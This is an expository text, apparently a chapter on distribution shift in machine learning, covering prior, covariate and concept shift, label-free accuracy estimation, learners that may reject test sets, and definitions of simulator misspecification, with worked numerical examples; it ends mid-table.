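### A change in the mix of outcomes

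Suppose a diagnostic test detects 80 percent of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 percent of those who do not (its false-positive rate). In the validation data, 10 percent of patients have the disease. The test misses the disease in 2 percent of all patients and wrongly flags 4.5 percent, so its error rate is 6.5 percent. During an epidemic, the prevalence rises to 50 percent. If the disease looks the same as before, the sensitivity and false-positive rate do not change, and the error rate becomes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 percent.

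The weights now depend on the outcome. They are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for patients with the disease and 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for patients without it, which gives 1,000 validation cases an effective sample size of 360. The share of patients with a positive test who have the disease also rises, from 64 percent before the epidemic to 94 percent during it. A model that reports the old probabilities will therefore be miscalibrated, whereas under covariate shift a model that reports the correct p(y | x) stays calibrated.

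These weights require the new prevalence, which nobody has observed directly. But the analyst can count how many of the new patients test positive, and this rate depends on the prevalence π in a known way:

positive rate = 0.80 π + 0.05 (1 − π)

In the epidemic, the test flags 42.5 percent of patients. Solving for π gives (0.425 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.50, the correct prevalence, which the raw positive rate would have underestimated.

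Lipton and colleagues generalize this calculation to any number of classes. The *confusion matrix* records how often the classifier predicts each class when each class is the true one. Prior shift leaves these rates unchanged because the classifier's prediction depends on the outcome only through the input. The new rates of predicted labels are therefore the confusion matrix times the new class proportions, and inverting the matrix recovers the proportions. The method needs no retraining or density estimates, and it works even if the classifier is biased or poorly calibrated. Epidemiologists had used the same idea in the 1960s.

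The classifier must still distinguish the classes. If the test flagged 40 percent of patients whether or not they had the disease, the positive rate would be 40 percent at any prevalence, and the equation would have no unique solution. With a weak classifier, the estimate can be unreliable because the calculation divides by a small number, which magnifies sampling errors. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with more labeled and unlabeled cases and widens as the confusion matrix gets closer to having no inverse.

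In the example, an analyst with 1,000 validation cases and 1,000 unlabeled new patients would estimate the prevalence with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The main source of error is the sensitivity, which the analyst estimated from only 100 patients with the disease, so adding more unlabeled patients would not reduce the standard error much.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with one that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. The second method finds the class proportions that make the new inputs most likely, assuming the probabilities are correct for the original population. It can use more of the information in each prediction, but errors in the probabilities carry over into the estimate.

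The correction depends on accurate weights. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022) studies regression models trained with such weights. If the weights are correct and none exceeds W, the shift harms the model about as much as reducing the number of examples from n to n/W. If the weights are wrong, the model generally converges to the wrong function, and more data does not remove the error.

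Prior shift also occurs in simulation-based inference, where the target is the parameter θ. If the simulator is right but the real parameters follow some distribution other than the prior, p(x | θ) stays fixed and p(θ) changes. In the Gaussian example, if the real parameters follow N(2, 1) instead of N(0, 1), the weight on a simulated pair is exp(2θ − 2), and 10,000 validation pairs have an effective sample size of about 183. If the real parameters follow N(5, 1), the support condition still holds, but an analyst would need about 72 billion simulated pairs to match the precision of each pair drawn from the new distribution.

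Here the analyst can more easily simulate new pairs under the prior N(2, 1) and measure the loss on those. For a network that returns the exact posterior under the old prior, the loss rises by only about 0.02 nats, because 100 readings outweigh the prior. Both the new simulations and the weights are reliable only if the simulator is right for each θ.

### When covariate shift biases the fitted predictor

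Reweighting the validation loss corrects the estimate of a predictor's error but does not change the predictor. Shimodaira examined when parametric models also need correcting in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). If the class of predictors contains the true relation between input and target, unweighted maximum likelihood still converges to that relation under covariate shift. Otherwise, it converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be a poor one for the deployment inputs.

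Tian (2024) proves the first part in *Lecture 3*. At any fixed x, the expected log loss of a candidate predictor exceeds that of the true relation by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true relation therefore minimizes expected loss at every x, and so also under any averaging over x. When the model class lacks the true relation, no member is best at every x, so fitting trades accuracy at some inputs for accuracy at others according to the density of the training inputs.

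Suppose we fit a straight line to data from y = x², without noise, and the training inputs follow N(0, 1). The best line is flat, y = 1, with a mean squared error of 2. In deployment the inputs follow N(1, 1), and the flat line's error rises to 7. The best line for these inputs is y = 2x, with an error of 2. More training data from N(0, 1) would only bring the fit closer to the flat line. Weighting each training example by p*(x)/p(x), the ratio of the deployment input density to the training input density, would move the fit toward y = 2x. A model with a quadratic term would recover y = x² from either set of inputs, with or without weights.

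When the class is adequate, weighting can make the fit worse because it reduces the effective sample size without correcting anything. Shimodaira showed that uniform weights give the best weighted fit in this case when the sample is large. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) extends this result to finite samples and to comparisons with all other estimators. When the class is inadequate and the sample is moderate, the best weights lie between uniform and the full ratio, and Shimodaira proposed an information criterion for choosing them.

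Statisticians also use "misspecification" for the straight line's failure, but that failure comes from a predictor class that is too simple. Every training pair in the example comes from the true relation, so a richer class would solve the problem. A wrong simulator generates training pairs from the wrong relation, and a richer network would only reproduce that relation more accurately.

A predictor that has converged to the true relation can still have a misleading validation loss. In the example with groups A and B, the outcomes in group B might be harder to predict, so that even the best possible classifier errs on 20 percent of that group. That classifier would need no correction, but its unweighted error rate would still be 3.8 percent in validation and 12.8 percent in deployment.

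### Flexible models

Shimodaira's second case can still arise with modern predictors, which are much more flexible than straight lines, as Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on a function called the kernel. As the sample grows, the fit converges to the member of the predictor class closest to the true function, with distance averaged over the weighted input distribution. If the class contains the true function, or can approximate any function arbitrarily well, the weights do not affect the limit. Otherwise the unweighted fit converges to the wrong member, even if the class is flexible in other respects.

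Their simulations used training inputs centered on 0 and test inputs centered on 1.5. With a flexible Gaussian kernel and a smooth true function, the unweighted fit was slightly better than the weighted one. Weighting helped when they replaced the smooth function with one that was nearly a step, which the kernel's class of functions could not represent well. It also clearly helped when they restricted the fit to a straight line.

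Dockès and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They predicted whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers, training on about 90,000 people and testing on 9,000 with a different age distribution. Weighted training improved a linear model but worsened gradient boosting, a more flexible model. Gradient boosting was more accurate than the linear model with or without the age shift, so switching to it helped more than weighting the linear model. This evidence favors looking for a better predictor class before trying weighted training. Weighted validation is still needed whenever errors are more common in some parts of the input space than in others.

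### Labels that are missing selectively

The weighted loss assumes that the labeled validation cases are a fair sample of the original population, but often they are not, because someone decided which outcomes to record. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, and a hospital learns a blood-test result only if a doctor orders the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate the deployment loss when this problem occurs together with covariate shift.

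Let d be 1 if the outcome for a case is on record and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) now denote the probability that it is on record given the input x. The deployment loss is then

R* = E[ (p*(x) / p(x)) · (d / π(x)) · L(y, f(x)) ], where the average is over the original population

The first factor corrects for the change in inputs, and the second gives each labeled case extra weight to account for similar cases without labels. Suppose that in the earlier example the outcome is recorded for everyone in group A but only half of group B. Each labeled case from B then gets a weight of 12 instead of 6, and the effective sample size falls from 265 to about 136.

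Weights this large make the plain weighted average unstable, so Ulichney and Coston combine it with a model of the expected loss at each x. They fit this model to the labeled cases, average its predictions over the unlabeled deployment inputs, and use the weighted labeled cases to correct its errors. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the loss model and in the weights, so it is small if both are reasonably accurate.

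They tested the method on records from US intensive care units, treating one hospital as the source and three others with different patient populations as deployment sites. When they simulated the outcomes, so that the true loss was known, their estimator had the least bias at all three. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the loss, and its bias grew as labeling became more selective. The gain in overall accuracy was less consistent. The covariate-only method did about as well at one hospital, a method that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

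When real laboratory results replaced simulated outcomes, the corrections sometimes made a large difference. For a blood marker of heart strain, the uncorrected loss at the source hospital was well below the new estimate for two of the other hospitals. Nobody can check which figure was closer to the truth, because patients whose doctors didn't order the test have no result.

The method needs the support condition, a nonzero chance of a label at every x, and two assumptions that we cannot test directly with the data. The first is that, among patients with the same recorded inputs, having a label is unrelated to the outcome. The second is covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston simulated violations of each of these two assumptions. They let an unrecorded variable influence both testing and outcomes and, separately, changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in deployment. In both cases,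 every estimator they compared became more biased as the violation grew.

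## Concept shift and the limits of unlabelled data

Reweighting works when one conditional distribution stays fixed, either p(y | x) under covariate shift or p(x | y) under prior shift. *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and target, and it can occur without any change in the distribution of inputs.

A factory receives metal parts with colored tags. A red tag marks a defective part and a blue tag a sound one, and half of the parts are defective. A classifier that goes by the tags makes no errors on the factory's validation data. Then the supplier swaps the meaning of the two colors, and the classifier is wrong about every part. Half of the tags are still red, so inspecting more tags would not reveal the change. Half of the parts are also still defective, so the ratios p*(x)/p(x) and p*(y)/p(y) both equal 1, and reweighting by either one would not help.

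*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual definition of concept shift. As *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) restates it, concept shift occurs when p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes, or when p(y) stays the same and p(x | y) changes. The swapped tags meet both conditions. Prior shift also changes p(y | x), as in the epidemic, but there the new class proportions fully determine the change, which concept shift does not require.

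Other authors use the term, or its near-synonym "concept drift", differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that data stream researchers commonly use "concept drift" for any kind of change. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) follows this usage and counts covariate shift as a source of concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires both conditional distributions to change. It describes concept shift as the hardest type of shift because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It suggests that any remedy will need further learning, possibly from new labeled examples.

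### What unlabeled inputs can determine

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an analyst who knows the original distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of deployment inputs p*(x) exactly still cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment. The analyst also needs assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible p*(y | x).

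One direction of the proof is immediate, because if only one p*(y | x) is possible, the analyst knows the whole deployment distribution and can calculate any classifier's error.

For the other direction, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two candidates for p*(y | x), called p₁ and p₂, both fit everything the analyst knows but differ at some inputs that occur in deployment. Build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever p₁ gives class 1 the higher probability and predicts 1 wherever p₂ does. At each of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under p₁ than under p₂. Its two error rates differ by

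Σ p*(x) |p₁(1 | x) − p₂(1 | x)|

which is greater than zero. The analyst's data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate in both, and at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Covariate shift meets the requirement if the support condition holds, and prior shift meets it if the new class proportions can be determined from the inputs. But the two assumptions usually lead to different answers. Garg and colleagues show this with a mixture of two bell curves. A discrete version is easier to check by hand.

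Suppose the two classes are equally common. The input is 1 with probability 0.9 in class 1 and 0.3 in class 0, and is otherwise 0. The classifier predicts the class that equals the input, so it errs on 10 percent of class 1 and 30 percent of class 0, or 20 percent overall. The share of inputs that are 1 is 60 percent in the original data and 78 percent in deployment.

Under covariate shift, the classifier's error rate at each input stays the same. The classifier is wrong on 25 percent of the cases with input 1 and 12.5 percent of those with input 0, so the new error rate is 0.78 × 25 + 0.22 × 12.5 = 22.25 percent. Under prior shift, the error rate within each class stays the same. The share π of class 1 must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78, which gives π = 0.8 and an error rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 percent.

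| | Original data | Deployment, if covariate shift | Deployment, if prior shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inputs equal to 1 | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Cases in class 1 | 50% | 61.25% | 80% |
| Class 1 among inputs equal to 1 | 75% | 75% | 92.3% |
| Class 1 among inputs equal to 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 36.4% |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 22.25% | 14% |

The classifier has become worse under one assumption and better under the other, and the unlabeled inputs look the same in both cases. Without either assumption, any error rate from 0 to 100 percent is consistent with the data.

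Garg and colleagues also overstate their example when they say that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. If the classes are equally common in the original data, a classifier with its cutoff halfway between the two bell curves has the same error rate under both assumptions, by symmetry. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

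In the discrete example, if the analyst knows that one of the two shifts has occurred, a few labels would usually be enough to tell which. The best cases to label are those with input 0, of which 12.5 percent belong to class 1 under covariate shift and 36.4 percent under prior shift. With 50 such labels, the analyst could conclude that prior shift occurred if at least 12 of the cases belong to class 1, and covariate shift otherwise, and would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

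*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many labels are needed for a harder task, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The set includes every class whose score is below that class's threshold. The target is for the set to contain the true label in, say, 90 percent of the cases in each class. Returning every label meets this target but is useless, so the thresholds should be as low as the target allows.

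Their impossibility argument uses two deployment distributions with the same inputs. In the first, a class occurs only among inputs where its scores are low. In the second, it also occurs where its scores are high, so covering it requires a higher threshold. A method without deployment labels behaves identically in both cases. If it covers the class in the second, its sets are larger than necessary in the first, however many unlabeled inputs it has.

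Labelled data from deployment makes it possible to estimate the thresholds. The total number of labels needed for K classes grows as K log K / ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the thresholds. For 10 classes, 90 percent coverage and 95 percent confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples of a class before it can exclude that class from any prediction set.

### Two explanations for the same change

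The background knowledge an analyst uses to choose between assuming prior shift and assuming covariate shift may hold for one set of inputs and fail for another. Tasche shows that prior shift still holds after an analyst drops or merges input variables, but that covariate shift often does not.

Suppose a disease affects 20 percent of people between 40 and 60 and 50 percent of people over 60, in both the old population and the new one. If a model takes the age group as its input, the shift between the populations is only covariate shift. But suppose the records state only that a person is over 40. If the two age groups were equally large in the old population, 35 percent of people over 40 had the disease. If 80 percent of people over 40 in the new population are over 60, the figure is 44 percent. The relation between the recorded input and the disease has changed, even though the risk within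 each age group is the same.

A fault in data processing can produce a similar effect. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave, so if listening really falls, more of them will leave. But recorded listening can also fall because a failed join between two database tables replaced some activity counts with zeros, even though the subscribers' behavior has not changed.

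Leest and colleagues simulated both causes on real data and compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting treats the change as covariate shift. Optimal transport pairs each new input with a labeled past case and uses that case's label, which assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departures the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

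| Cause of the lower recorded activity | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, or when both causes were present, the method did worse than simply assuming that performance had not changed. Leest and colleagues recommend recording what happens inside the data pipeline, so that engineers can reproduce a known fault on labeled data and estimate its effect separately from changes in the population. In their experiments, this generally improved the estimates because it added information about the cause that the inputs alone did not contain. Simulation-based inference has a similar ambiguity, since an unusual observation may come from an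 unusual parameter value or from a wrong simulator.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Despite the impossibility result, many methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabeled inputs, and some are accurate on standard benchmarks. The simplest method uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, where confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. In the discrete example, a classifier that reports the correct original probabilities is 75 percent confident on input 1 and 87.5 percent confident on input 0. Its average confidence in deployment is 77.75 percent, so the estimated error rate is 22.25 percent. This is the error rate under covariate shift, so the estimate is wrong if the shift is a prior shift.

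Neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, so average confidence can be wrong even under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) to reduce this problem:

1. Give each labeled validation case a score based on the classifier's confidence.
2. Choose a threshold t such that the share of validation cases scoring below t equals the error rate on the validation data.
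3. Estimate the error rate in deployment as the share of new inputs that score below t.

One method estimates a classifier's error rate on unlabelled inputs by choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the validation error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 8 percent of validation cases and 8 percent have a confidence below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 15 percent of the new inputs fall below 0.6, the estimated error rate is 15 percent. The method assumes that the share of inputs below the threshold will keep matching the share of errors. It does not require the confidence values to be accurate probabilities.

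Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers, using deployment labels only to check the estimates. After they calibrated the classifier on the original data, the best version of ATC missed the true accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points for average confidence. Across their benchmarks, ATC's estimates were typically two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

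ATC did much worse when the new images showed subgroups of a class that were absent from the training data. On four data sets of this kind, the same version of ATC had average errors from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the other methods did worse. On one of the four, Garg and colleagues used labels from shifts among familiar subgroups to correct a rival method based on differences in confidence. This reduced the rival method's average error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any such labels.

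The proof that ATC works covers only a simple model with two features, one that determines the label and one that correlates with it. The proof allows the correlation to change in deployment but requires the distribution of the first feature within each class to stay the same. If that feature's range shrinks toward the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

Methods from 2026 refine or replace this approach, and each makes its own assumption. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls ATC "heuristic yet effective" and gives each predicted class a separate threshold. This allows the relationship between confidence and accuracy to differ between predicted classes, but the method still assumes that the relationship within each class stays the same in deployment.

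*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses optimal transport to compare a detector's outputs on new data with the mix of labels in its training data. Most of its estimated error rates were within 0.1 of the true rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels. Because the method uses the training labels as its reference, it is best suited to deployments where the true mix of classes has changed little. An epidemic, for example, would change that mix and make the reference wrong.

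Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, return to weighting but avoid estimating the full ratio p*(x)/p(x). They sort each input variable, and the model's predictions, into 10 bins. They then choose the weights on the labeled data that reproduce the share of deployment cases in each bin while changing the original distribution least. On tabular data, their estimates of deployment error were 30 to 70 percent better than those of earlier methods. The method needs some model that performs well on both the original and the deployment data. Without one, they say, no reweighting method can be expected to give accurate estimates.

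All these methods take their information about labels from the original data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source, a large model trained on broad data. The model is CLIP, which matches images with text. The method rescales CLIP's confidence to make it comparable with the classifier's, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It measures how well the classifier agrees with this average and, as in ATC, converts the agreement into an error rate using a threshold from labeled validation data.

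Across 18 comparisons, this method had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method, which uses optimal transport. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another large model, raised the average to 7.32, so the result depends on the choice of reference model. An outside model adds information because it can reveal errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. But Li and colleagues assume covariate shift, and the reference model must be right about the new data. If CLIP had learned the old meaning of the factory's tags, it would label every part as the classifier does, and both sets of labels would be wrong.

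### Learners that may refuse

A method that always returns an estimate will also return one when its assumption is false. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed that a learning algorithm should be allowed to refuse instead. The algorithm receives labeled training data and unlabeled test inputs, and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. In the simplest setting, the same unknown function labels both data sets, and the algorithm must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

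- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

An algorithm that always rejects is sound but not complete. The conditions require no assumption about the test inputs, but the known efficient algorithms need training inputs from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

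One such algorithm compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input variables, such as the average of x₁x₂². It rejects if any moment up to degree k differs too much between the training and test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works when the true function lies between two polynomials of low degree whose average squared gap on the training inputs is small. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, the gap is also small on the test inputs, and the fitted polynomial cannot be far from the true function there.

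In general, no function in the class labels both the training and test data perfectly. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any function in the class achieves. The guarantee then contains a term proportional to λ, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it. Estimating λ generally requires test labels, because λ depends on how they relate to the training labels.

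The latest work improves the rest of the guarantee. Earlier versions bounded the test error by λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the middle term with a quantity called *shift multiaccuracy error*. For a classifier h and a class of functions F, it is the largest value over all f in F of

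P*( h(x) ≠ f(x) ) − P( y ≠ f(x) )

The first probability is how often h and f disagree on test inputs, and the second is the training error of f. Neither involves test labels. Let f be the function that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a test case, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong, so the test error of h is at most the rate of disagreement plus the test error of f. The rate of disagreement is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus the training error of f, and the training and test errors of f add up to λ. So the test error of h is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ.

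An algorithm that accepts only when the shift multiaccuracy error is at most ε thus guarantees a test error of at most λ + ε. If nothing has shifted and the best function in the class errs on 5 percent of cases, λ is 10 percent, and the guarantee improves from 15 percent plus ε to 10 percent plus ε. Stavropoulos also showed that this form of the problem is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect labels. For linear classifiers on d Gaussian inputs, a broad family of algorithms needs a running time of at least d raised to a power of order 1/ε, and the best known algorithm needs a power of about 1/ε².

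Rejecting a whole test set is drastic if only a few inputs are unusual. In a related framework, *PQ learning*, the algorithm abstains on individual inputs instead. It must be accurate where it predicts, and may abstain on only a small share of the training distribution. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) fit a classifier, then search among inputs with the same predicted label for groups that are much more common in the test data than in the training data. They discard each group they find and repeat the search. For logical formulas made of s alternative conditions on d binary inputs, this reduces the exponent of d in the running time from about √s to the order of (log s)². Their method also yields all-or-nothing algorithms that must accept the test set when the two input distributions are close but not identical,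 which the original completeness condition does not require.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the training inputs may have any distribution, learning with the option to reject a whole test set is as hard as learning with the option to abstain on single inputs. An algorithm that rejects a test set has detected a difference from the training data, and the paper shows how to use that ability to decide when to abstain on single inputs. Abstaining on single inputs was already known to be computationally hard for basic classes, so rejecting whole test sets is hard too. An efficient algorithm therefore needs assumptions about the training distribution, even for linear classifiers.

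None of these algorithms can protect the factory. The mix of tags is the same before and after the swap, so the algorithm must accept to satisfy completeness. The classifier's shift multiaccuracy error is zero. But any rule based on the tags has training and test errors that add up to 1, so λ is 1, and the guarantee allows an error rate of up to 100 percent.

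## How misspecification differs from the three shifts

A network trained on a misspecified simulator learns from simulated data, whereas the factory's classifier was trained on real parts. Researchers define misspecification in several ways, and even a simple example can be misspecified under one definition but not another. Whether misspecification is a separate kind of failure or a form of concept shift depends on the definition and on what the parameters represent.

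### Whether any parameter reproduces the data

The oldest definition concerns the simulator and leaves the prior aside. Each parameter value θ gives a distribution of data p(x | θ), and the model is misspecified if none of these equals the real distribution:

p(x | θ) ≠ p*(x) for every θ

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* cites White (1982) for this definition, and appliedAI's review *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* takes it from Walker (2013). Bernardo and Smith's *Bayesian Theory* (1994) makes a matching distinction between a *closed* setting, where the real distribution is one the model can produce, and an *open* setting, where it is not. According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the difference matters to a Bayesian because it affects where the posterior concentrates as data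 accumulate. This is the true parameter in the closed setting, but in the open setting it is usually the *pseudo-true parameter*, the closest approximation the model offers.

The definition is very strict. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) adopts it but acknowledges that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree. The definition therefore does not distinguish a slightly wrong simulator from a useless one.

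The definition also makes sense only if p*(x) describes repeated measurements under one fixed condition. Black-hole mergers have different masses, so the signals from many mergers follow a mixture of distributions. No single pair of masses reproduces that mixture, even if the simulator is perfect.

### Whether the simulated data resemble the real data overall

A network for neural posterior estimation learns from the whole prior predictive distribution p(x), so the prior affects its training too. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* therefore calls a model well specified if

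D[ p(x) ‖ p*(x) ] < ϑ

where p*(x) is now the distribution of all the real data sets of interest, D measures how far apart two distributions are, and ϑ is the largest gap the analyst will accept. For D, the paper uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a kernel-based distance that analysts can estimate from samples.

Under this definition, a wrong prior is a form of misspecification even if the simulator is exact. The paper includes the prior because, with a finite number of simulations, a network trained under the wrong prior has too few training examples of the data it will be used on. Deistler and colleagues also include the prior, calling a model misspecified when the observed data lie outside the range that the prior and simulator together can generate. Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, use the term for a structurally wrong simulator,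 a prior that conflicts with the data, and data unlike any simulation.

The size of the gap between real and simulated data can be a poor guide to how much it raises the network's loss. In the Gaussian example, if the real parameters follow N(2, 1) rather than N(0, 1), the real and simulated distributions of the sample mean x̄ differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 1.98 nats, but the loss rises by only 0.02 nats. If the readings have variance 4 instead, the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats, but the loss rises by about 1.49 nats. This second divergence would be about 80 nats if computed on the full set of 100 readings, so the measured gap depends on which features of the data the analyst compares.

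### Whether the expected summaries match

Marin, Pillai and colleagues built this dependence into a definition. Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, call a model *compatible* with a summary statistic if it can reproduce the value that the statistic approaches on real data as the sample grows. Let b(θ) be the expected summary under the simulator at θ, and b* the expected summary of the real data. The model is compatible if the smallest distance between them is zero:

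ε* = inf over θ of d( b(θ), b* ) = 0

The model is incompatible if ε* is positive. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, adopted incompatibility as the relevant notion of misspecification for *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), an older method that draws parameters from the prior and keeps those whose simulated summaries are close to the observed ones. ABC uses only the summaries, so a mismatch that leaves them unchanged cannot affect its output. The same is true of a network that receives only summaries.

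In the Gaussian example with real variance 4, the model is compatible with the sample mean, because b(θ) = θ can take any value. Adding the sample variance makes it incompatible, because the expected summaries are (θ, 1) in the simulator and (θ, 4) in reality, which are always at least 3 apart. Frazier and colleagues point out that incompatibility is more likely when there are more summaries than parameters.

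Marin and colleagues give a subtler case, deciding whether data came from a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have variance 1 and an unknown center. The mean, median and variance have the same expected values under both models, so ABC could not tell the models apart using these three summaries. The median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their own median, approaches 0.674 for normal data and 0.490 for Laplace data, wherever the center is. With that summary alone, ABC identified the right model with near certainty in large samples.

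A compatible model can still give the wrong parameter. Another of their summaries is the average fourth power of the readings, which approaches 6 for Laplace data centered on 0. For a normal distribution with center θ, the expected value is θ⁴ + 6θ² + 3, which equals 6 when θ is about 0.68 or −0.68. The normal model is therefore compatible with this summary, but only when θ differs from the data's true center of 0.

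Compatibility also concerns only expected values. Frazier and colleagues remark that a wrong variance would have little impact on their Gaussian example if the analyst used only the sample mean. That holds for the posterior's location but not its width. When the true variance is 4 instead of the assumed 1, sample means scatter twice as widely around the true parameter as in the training simulations, and the network's 95 percent intervals contain that parameter only about 67 percent of the time.

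Choosing summaries that the simulator can match may thus protect an analysis from some errors. But Frazier and colleagues warn that this will be difficult, if not impossible, in practice, because the analyst does not know how the simulator is wrong.

### Wrong posteriors from a model that fits

*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator with a constant offset. The real readings follow N(θ, σ²), but the simulator draws from N(θ + λ, σ²). Setting the simulator's parameter to the true value minus λ always reproduces the real data, so this is the closed setting. Yet the posterior concentrates on that value, and its error of λ does not shrink with more readings.

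An instrument that reverses the sign of every reading is a more extreme case. In the Gaussian example, the real readings then follow N(−θ, 1), which the simulator reproduces exactly at the parameter −θ. Because the prior is symmetric around zero, the prior predictive distribution is unchanged, and so is the range of every expected summary. The model is well specified under all three definitions, but its 95 percent intervals contain the true parameter only about 8 percent of the time. Like the swapped tags, the reversed sign changes the relationship between input and target but not the distribution of inputs.

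In *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024) propose a definition that does cover such cases. They assume that real parameters and data have a joint distribution p*(θ, x). If the prior is correct, a simulator is misspecified when its posterior p(θ | x) differs from the real one, p*(θ | x), for some set of parameters and data. This definition is about whether the inferred parameters are right, but it applies only if the parameters have true values.

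AppliedAI's review lists the lack of a common, precise definition of misspecification among the field's open problems. The disagreement over the definition matters in practice because a method that detects or corrects misspecification in one sense may not detect or correct it in another.

### The shifts in terms of parameters and data

Suppose for now that every real data set has a true parameter. The input is then the data x, the target is the parameter θ, and we can describe the three shifts in terms of the simulator and the prior.

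*Prior shift* is the case of a right simulator with a wrong prior.

*Covariate shift* changes p(x) but leaves the posterior p(θ | x) fixed. This is unusual in simulation-based inference, because changing only the prior or only the simulator normally changes the posterior. It arises when the data alone determine which cases the scientist sees. Suppose a detector stores only data sets with a sample mean above 1. The stored data sets are distributed differently from the full set, but the posterior for each one is unchanged.

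*Concept shift* includes the case of a wrong simulator with the right prior, since p(θ) stays the same and p(x | θ) changes.

The table applies this to the Gaussian example, starting from the assumed process and making one change at a time. In the third row, each reading has a 10 percent chance of coming from N(5, 1) instead of N(θ, 1), perhaps because of interference. The network always returns the exact posterior of the assumed model given x̄, so its validation loss is −0.889 nats in every row.

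| Change in the real process | What stays fixed | Does some parameter reproduce the data? | Loss on real data (nats) | Can reweighting help? | Can more simulations help? |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Parameters follow N(2, 1) | p(x given θ) | Yes | −0.869 | Yes, by θ | Yes |
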